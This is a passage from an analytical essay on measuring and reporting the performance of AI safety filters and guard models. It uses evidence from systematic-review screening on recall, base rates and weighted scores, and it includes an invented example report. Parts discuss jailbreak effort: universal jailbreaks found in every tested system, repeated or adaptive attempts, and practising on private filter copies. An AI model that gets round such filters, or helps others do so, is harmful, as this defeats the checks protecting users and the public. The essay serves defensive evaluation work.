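If a filter catches 99% of attempts and its errors are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Someone who learns from each refusal should need fewer tries. Recall per attempt doesn't account for repetition or learning, which is why developers such as Anthropic report how many attempts and hours red-teamers needed to find a serious weakness.

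The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, also measures the effort needed to bypass safeguards. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it examined. But finding one for biological misuse took experts 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the increase as from minutes to several hours.

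That is a large improvement, but several hours is not much for someone willing to spend weeks on a weapon. The figure also measures only the time it takes to discover a working technique. Once someone shares it, the next person may need almost no time or skill. Results depend on who does the testing and what they know about the system, so hours from two teams are hard to compare. And if software takes over part of the search, a count of expert hours will understate how much searching an attacker can do.

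Unlike recall, the effort an attacker needs to get past the screen helps show whether the operator has time to react. If an attacker needs hundreds of attempts, the failed ones will probably trigger enough flags for the operator to restrict the account before one succeeds, unless the attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts or practises on another system.

### What one miss costs

In a systematic review, a missed paper often makes little difference. The thoracic surgery researchers repeated the meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, without the papers the models had missed. Most results were similar, but for two outcomes, overall survival and lymph node dissection, a statistically significant positive effect became a nonsignificant negative one.

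Larger studies of shortened literature searches suggest how often this happens. Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, recalculated 2,512 Cochrane meta-analyses using only the studies listed in the PubMed database. This kept 88.6% of the studies, a share close to the recall of many language-model screeners. The estimated effect changed by less than 5% in 81% of the meta-analyses, and statistical significance changed in 6.5%. About 4% lost all their data. Half of the meta-analyses had four studies or fewer, so losing even one could change the result.

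Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2018), in *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, asked the people who had written 60 Cochrane reviews whether their conclusions would change without the studies that abbreviated searches missed. If a loss of certainty counted as a change, conclusions changed in 8% to 27% of the reviews, depending on the search. For searches that combined databases or added reference lists, the risk of reaching the opposite conclusion was about 2%. In the smaller study *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening*, seven of nine shortened reviews led to the same conclusion as the full version, and the other two had too little information to support any conclusion.

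These results come from searches that missed papers, and a model that excludes papers may lose different kinds of study. This matters because a pooled estimate depends less on how many studies are missing than on whether the missing ones are unusual. In *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*, Norman, Leeflang and colleagues (2019) simulated stopping the screening early in 48 reviews. Average recall was 70%, but the estimates were off by only 1.3% on average. A screener with higher recall could still distort the estimates more if it regularly missed older or smaller studies.

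Review teams have other ways to find a missed paper. In *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*, Waffenschmidt, Sieben and colleagues (2023) found that people screening alone missed 29 studies across 11 searches. Reference lists and study registries turned up 24 of them, and the other five would not have changed any conclusion. In *The semi-automation of title and abstract screening*, checking cited references recovered 10 of 17 studies that a partly automated process had wrongly excluded.

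Nothing similar reduces the harm of missing a dangerous output when one output is enough to cause it. An agent's thousands of harmless actions don't make up for deleting a company's database. A single answer that encourages a user in crisis to attempt suicide can also do irreversible damage. Marshall and colleagues cite a survey of 556 guideline developers and policymakers, who said they would accept a median 10% risk of a wrong answer from a faster review. That tolerance makes sense for evidence that others can later correct, but it can't be used to decide how many of these dangerous outputs a filter may miss.

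Other harms require help over a long period, as in OpenAI's threat model for biological weapons. Google's assessment of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Kramár and colleagues quote, similarly refers to help with "some stages of some harm journeys". An operator facing such a project is in a position more like a review team's, but only if the filter's later decisions can correct its earlier ones.

### Recall over several dangerous outputs

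Suppose a filter has a recall of *r* for each output, and a harmful project needs *n* dangerous outputs. If the errors are independent, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If a filter has a recall of 0.80 and its errors are independent, the chance that it catches at least one of five dangerous outputs is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 0.9997. If the errors fully coincide, the filter catches either all five or none, and the chance stays at 0.80.

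Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. For example, a filter might miss every dangerous output from one person in ten, because of that person's subject or writing style, and catch each dangerous output from everyone else independently with probability 8/9. Its average recall per output would still be 0.80.

| Dangerous outputs | Independent errors | One person in ten always missed | Fully coinciding errors |
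|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 20 | almost 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

In the middle case, outputs after the second lead to almost no further detections, because nearly everyone still undetected is someone the filter never catches. After five outputs, an operator that assumed misses were independent would expect to have missed about one in 3,000 of the people it was trying to detect, but it would actually have missed one in ten.

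Some evidence suggests that errors do coincide. The test set that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited contained 1,120 groups of identical texts. Without a language model, the filter gave every member of a group the same final status in all but 13 groups, so sending the same text again gave it almost no new chance to catch that text. The answers in a real project differ, but they share a subject and a user. A user who adapts will also reuse whatever got past the filter before, which makes the errors coincide more.

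The 0.9997 is also only the chance of noticing the person. Noticing them prevents harm if the operator acts on the flag before they finish the project, for example by restricting the account. If software only blocks the flagged answer, the person can ask again until a version gets through.

Repetition favours an attacker who needs only one dangerous answer. If errors are independent, a filter with a recall of 0.80 has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of catching all five of an attacker's attempts, so at least one gets through about two times in three. The same filter would almost certainly catch at least one of the answers if the attacker needed all five.

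## Reporting a filter so that others can judge it

People outside the company that runs a filter usually can't repeat its tests, so they depend on what the company publishes. Researchers who study screening for systematic reviews can repeat each other's tests more easily, since anyone can rerun a screener on the same abstracts, but their papers often leave out figures that readers need.

### What screening papers leave out

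In *LLM4SCREENLIT*, Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd examined 29 papers that tested language models as screeners. Seventeen reported accuracy, but only seven (24%) gave all four counts of the two-by-two table. None of the five that claimed work savings accounted for the consequences of missing relevant papers. The 29 papers were a convenience sample, so these shares are only a rough guide to the field.

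Leaving out misses can make a poor screener look worthwhile. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 1* (Baser, 2026) describes a comparison in which a fully automated workflow saved 81.1% of the time but found only 48.4% of the eligible papers, compared with 88.7% for people working without AI.

Madeyski and colleagues also reanalysed a 2025 benchmark by Delgado-Chaves and others, which tested 18 models on three biomedical reviews. The table shows results for four of the models on the first review, in which 172 of 4,501 records were relevant.

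| Model | Relevant papers found, of 172 | Irrelevant papers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0 | 0 | 96.2% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0 | 3 | 96.1% |
| Llama 3 Athene 70B | 47 | 82 | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82 | 281 | 91.8% |

The two most accurate models found none of the relevant papers, and the least accurate model found more than any other. The benchmark's abstract summarised the results by the number of records each model classified correctly. The highest number in this review was 4,329, which a program could match by rejecting every record. Across all three reviews, 46 of the 54 results missed more than half of the relevant papers. Readers can see this only because Delgado-Chaves and colleagues published the complete counts.

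### Whether a weighted score suits filters

Madeyski and colleagues recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely a screener's decisions match the reference standard. With TP, FP, TN and FN for the true and false positives and negatives:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect screener has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. The score is undefined if a screener gives every record the same verdict. Because MCC gives equal weight to misses and false alarms, the researchers also propose a weighted version, which multiplies the counts of true positives and false negatives by a weight *w* before applying the formula. Their default weight is 10, which assumes a miss matters ten times as much as a false alarm.

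They tested both versions on the software engineering benchmark of Huotala and colleagues. One of its reviews had 9,695 records, 515 of them relevant.

| Model | Relevant papers missed | Irrelevant papers flagged | Accuracy | MCC | Weighted MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 326 (63%) | 213 | 94.4% | 0.387 | 0.466 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 226 (44%) | 331 | 94.3% | 0.481 | 0.604 |
| GPT-4o | 30 (6%) | 1,743 | 81.7% | 0.401 | 0.724 |
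| GPT-4.1 nano | 10 (2%) | 7,598 | 21.5% | 0.093 | 0.228 |

The weighted score ranks GPT-4o first, which is a sensible choice for a review. GPT-4.1 nano found 20 more papers but raised nearly 6,000 more false alarms, and the extra papers add little to its score.

The weight of 10 has a weaker basis. Madeyski and colleagues write that they have no independent rationale for it, and one of the papers they examined used 30. They support it mainly by showing that MCC and the weighted version rank different models first in 12 of 22 reviews. In each of those 12, a weight below 7 was enough to change the choice.

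That support depends on the base rate. Giving positives a weight of 10 has the same effect on the score as making them ten times as common. In the review above, where about 5% of records were relevant, GPT-4o overtakes GPT-4.1 mini at a weight of about 3.3. If one item in 100,000 were relevant and both models kept the same error rates, GPT-4o would overtake at a weight of about 18,000. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), a study of automated power-line inspection, derives the same scaling for cost ratios and asks researchers to state the base rate behind any ratio they take from a benchmark.

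In the running example of ten million outputs a day, there would be reason to switch the strict filter off if a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm. The filter's 5,000 false alarms and ten misses would together be as bad as 5,100 false alarms, while the 100 misses without a filter would be as bad as only 1,000. Yet the filter's weighted score at that ratio is 0.37, which looks respectable.

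Raising the weight doesn't fully solve the problem, because the weight isn't quite the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm. By a direct count of harm, the GPT-3.5 profile becomes better than the strict filter once a miss is as bad as about 580,000 false alarms, but the weighted score ranks the strict filter higher until the weight reaches about 1.2 million. The same mismatch appears in one of the reviews that Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed. With a miss counted as 10 false alarms, the stricter of two thresholds had a slightly higher error total (177 against 175) but a much better weighted score (0.330 against 0.195). They see this as an advantage, since the score gives credit for correct exclusions, which save reviewers work. But letting a harmless answer through an output filter doesn't save anyone any reading.

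The weighted score is a reasonable way to rank screeners for a review, but it is a poor headline figure for a filter. Operators disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and the ratio may be in the hundreds of thousands. If a developer publishes the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, along with a base rate, readers can apply whatever ratio they believe.

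### What review guidance asks for

*Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint position of four organisations that publish evidence syntheses: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. It allows reviewers to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of the review. People must oversee the AI, and the reviewers remain responsible for the result. Reviewers must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible. They should give the tool's name, version and date of use, justify the choice with evidence that the tool works for this kind of review, and disclose its limitations and any financial interest in it.

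The position sets no minimum recall. It supports a set of recommendations called RAISE. In *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair, who were involved in that work, say that the field has no consensus on what level of performance is good enough. Some respondents to a survey about this question were unsure what precision and recall meant, according to slides from ICASR, an international group that works on automating reviews.

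PRISMA, the usual checklist for systematic reviews, already recommends reporting a screening classifier's version, training and any validation, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*. Holst, Moenck and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*, propose an extension that adds the full prompts, settings such as thresholds, and separate counts of the records that AI and people excluded. They offer it as a starting point because no formal consensus process has endorsed it.

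A paper could follow some of this guidance and still mislead. Holst and colleagues list accuracy among the measures that reviewers may report. The journal Research Synthesis Methods asks papers that claim to reduce workload for "one or more" measures from a list that includes accuracy, so a paper could report accuracy alone. *LLM4SCREENLIT* has a stricter checklist, which requires all four counts, the share of relevant papers lost and a rule for failed outputs. For a tool that a team will use, it also requires a maximum loss fixed in advance.

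Most of this would also work for an output filter. The main gap is the base rate. Review guidance has little reason to ask for it separately, because readers can calculate it from the four counts of a finished review. The counts from a filter's test set depend on how many dangerous examples the testers put in, so they don't show how common dangerous outputs are in real use.

### What developers report about safety filters

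Many published filters are guard models, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Their developers often report F1 scores. *CourtGuard* (2026) primarily reports accuracy and F1, and adds precision, recall and specificity for one set of attacks that people had checked. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, defines error rates for both false positives and false negatives and explains why each matters, but also tabulates F1. More usefully, *TWGuard* reports the false positive rate alongside precision, recall and F1.

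F1 depends on precision, so it changes with the share of dangerous items in the test set. *Safety-Flag* gives average error rates for four older guard models. The last two columns below are calculated from those rates.

| Guard model | Recall | False positive rate | F1 if half the items are dangerous | Flags per correct flag if 1 in 10,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 89.1% | 13.1% | 0.88 | about 1,500 |
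| Aegis 7B | 83.3% | 18.7% | 0.82 | about 2,200 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 65.5% | 4.8% | 0.77 | about 730 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 49.8% | 3.8% | 0.65 | about 760 |

WildGuard has the best F1 and misses only a third as many dangerous items as Llama Guard, but it raises twice as many flags for each correct one. An operator choosing between them needs both error rates, which F1 does not show. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, has a similar weakness. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early oesophageal cancer, warns that a low false positive rate can still mean a prohibitive number of false alarms when disease is rare.

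Some recent work states a base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors of AI behaviour, calculates precision at a chosen base rate from recall and specificity. *HALLMARK* (2026) does the same for tools that look for invented citations. If 2% of citations were invented, only 4% of the flags from GPT-5.1 would be correct. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) proposes that researchers should never apply a precision figure from one base rate at another, a rule that would prevent many errors.

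AI companies publish different kinds of figures about their filters. OpenAI has given recall for its monitors, and in one case precision, but no false positive rate for a monitor on its own. Anthropic has given its filter's refusal rate on real traffic and its red-teaming results, but not how many of the refusals were wrong. None of these figures measures recall on the dangerous requests people actually send.

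Neighbouring fields have similar reporting gaps. Gabani's *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) surveyed 18 sources on fraud detection and investigation and found none that reported a cost per decision or showed whether the model's confidence was calibrated.

### Precision at assumed base rates

An October 2026 test of a commercial filter comes closer to what outsiders need. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, evaluated Tuteliq Detect, which screens users' messages on platforms with young users. It screens human writing rather than AI outputs, but the reporting problem is the same. The test used 2,332 synthetic messages in six categories of harm. About half were harmless, and most of those were written to resemble harmful ones.

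Tuzhykov reported recall and the false positive rate with 95% intervals, along with a cautious estimate of precision at base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The estimate uses the lower end of the recall interval and the upper end of the false positive interval. The table shows three of the categories for messages in English, and its last column extends the calculation to a much lower base rate.

| Category | Recall (lower end of interval) | False positive rate (upper end of interval) | Cautious precision at 1% | At 5% | At 10% | At 0.01% |
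|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 84.9% (77.4%) | 0% (3.2%) | 20% | 56% | 73% | 0.24% |
| Money-mule recruitment | 94.1% (88.3%) | 1.7% (6.1%) | 13% | 43% | 62% | 0.15% |
| Social engineering | 92.5% (86.4%) | 4.3% (9.6%) | 8% | 32% | 50% | 0.09% |

For payment fraud, the filter raised no false alarms, so its precision on the test set was 100%. But the set had fewer than 120 harmless messages in that category, too few to rule out a false positive rate of 3.2%. With that false positive rate and a base rate of 1%, about one flag in five would be correct.

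Tuzhykov also recorded the software release used in the test and sent every message through it three times. The decision changed at least once for 3.2% of messages. Recall was 93.6% on harmful messages written by Claude but 67.9% on a small set written by Qwen, a model family that supplied none of the main test messages. Recall on messages written by people may therefore be lower than the overall figure.

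The company that commissioned the study was working for Tuteliq. Tuteliq gave free access to the service and saw the manuscript only to correct factual errors. Tuzhykov discloses all this, as the review guidance would require.

A base rate of 1% may be realistic for some messaging platforms, but it is far too high for most output filters. That rate is about 60 times the rate at which GPT-5.4 helped with violent wrongdoing and 270 times the rate at which it gave unsafe help involving self-harm.

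Because *SITO* includes both error rates, readers can calculate precision at any base rate. It is harder for them to make up for too few harmless test messages. To show that a false positive rate is below 0.05%, a tester needs about 6,000 harmless messages with no false alarms. Those messages should come from ordinary traffic, since messages built to look harmful will inflate the false positive rate.

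### A report for an invented filter

The table below reports on an invented filter that checks a chatbot's answers for help with biological weapons. The last column marks which rows are taken or adapted from review practice.

| What to report | Entry for the invented filter | From review practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Version 2.3, tested in September 2026 | Yes |
| Who tested it | The developer's own staff | Yes |
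| Unit | One answer, read with the conversation before it | No |
| Reference standard | Two biology experts, with a third to settle disagreements | Yes |
| Base rate | About 1 in 100,000 answers, but possibly 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million | No |
| Source of the base rate | 40,000 answers from the previous model's traffic, sampled by classifier score | No |
| All four counts | 372 true positives, 28 false negatives, 60 false positives, 99,940 true negatives | Yes |
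| Recall | 93.0% (90.1–95.1%) | Yes |
| Recall by kind of case | Single requests 233 of 240; long conversations 139 of 160 | Adapted |
| False positive rate | 0.060% (0.047–0.077%), on harmless answers from real traffic | Yes |
| Flag rate on real traffic | 0.064%, or 6,400 of ten million answers a day | Adapted |
| Precision at several base rates | 13% at 1 in 10,000; 1.5% at 1 in 100,000; 0.15% at 1 in a million | No |
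| Second-stage losses | A second model cleared 54 of the 60 false alarms but also 31 of the 372 correct flags, so overall recall is 85% (81–88%) | Adapted |
| Minimum recall set in advance | Lower end of the interval at least 90% | Yes |
| Sample of the unflagged | From one day, 3,000 of the 100,000 highest-scoring answers and 3,000 of the rest; none dangerous | Adapted |
| Failed classifications | 98 calls failed, and 10 failed again on a second try; those 10 count as flags and are among the 60 false positives | Yes |

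The first stage's recall of 93.0% meets the developer's minimum, but the whole system falls short because the second model discards too many correct flags. A developer that published only the 93.0% would appear to have met its minimum.

The sample of unflagged answers contained no misses, but by the rule of three, that result is compatible with up to 100 misses a day among the high-scoring answers and about 9,900 among the rest. Readers should therefore treat the 93.0% as recall on the developer's test cases, which may not resemble real requests.

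Madeyski and colleagues object to confidence intervals when a model has judged every record in a finished review, because there is no sampling error left to estimate. That objection doesn't apply to a filter, whose test cases stand in for future requests. Their warning against formulas that assume independent items is relevant, though. If the 400 dangerous cases were rewordings of a few dozen attacks, the interval for recall should be wider than those formulas give.

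Madeyski and colleagues want researchers to count an unreadable verdict as a flag, because a person would then check the record. At scale, this rule could add many flags. In three data sets that they reanalysed, between 1.7% and 2.0% of the calls to the model failed at first, though all succeeded on another try. If 1.7% of ten million answers counted as flags, they would add 170,000 to the invented filter's 6,400. A developer should retry failed calls first, count only the remaining failures as flags, and report the number of both initial and remaining failures.

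### What secrecy can justify withholding

Review guidance favours openness. Research Synthesis Methods requires complete code and public data sets, and *LLM4SCREENLIT* asks for prompts as well. But a company has good reason not to publish its filter's prompt or weights, because an attacker could run a private copy and refine a request until it got through, without getting a real account flagged. Gabani says this kind of risk is why so little public evidence exists about systems in use.

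A developer can also keep the threshold itself secret without withholding much that outsiders could use. They can't interpret a cut-off of 0.83 on a private score, but recall and the false positive rate tell them what effect it has. Gabani's checklist for evidence about deployed systems includes the decision threshold, but a filter's developer could satisfy the purpose of that item by publishing those two figures.

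Withholding overall counts is much harder to justify. An attacker who knows that a filter misses 7% of test cases still doesn't know which ones. Publishing a very low recall might encourage more people to try to get past the filter, but a company that withheld its counts for this reason would be hiding poor results from the customers and regulators who most need them.

Whether to publish recall for each kind of case is harder to decide. The invented report shows that the filter misses more in long conversations, which is useful to both customers and attackers. The developer could give these details to an outside evaluator and publish only the lowest recall, without naming the kind of case. It could also publish the size and result of its sample of unflagged answers without explaining exactly how it chose the sample.

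Commercial confidentiality is a different reason for secrecy. Tuzhykov published overall results and made the test messages available on request, but withheld the filter's verdict on each message because Tuteliq treats its responses as confidential. Readers can use the overall results to calculate precision at any base rate, but they can't check whether a particular miss was really a labelling mistake, which can matter a great deal when a category has only about 120 harmful messages. An outside evaluator could check those cases under a confidentiality agreement and publish the corrected counts.
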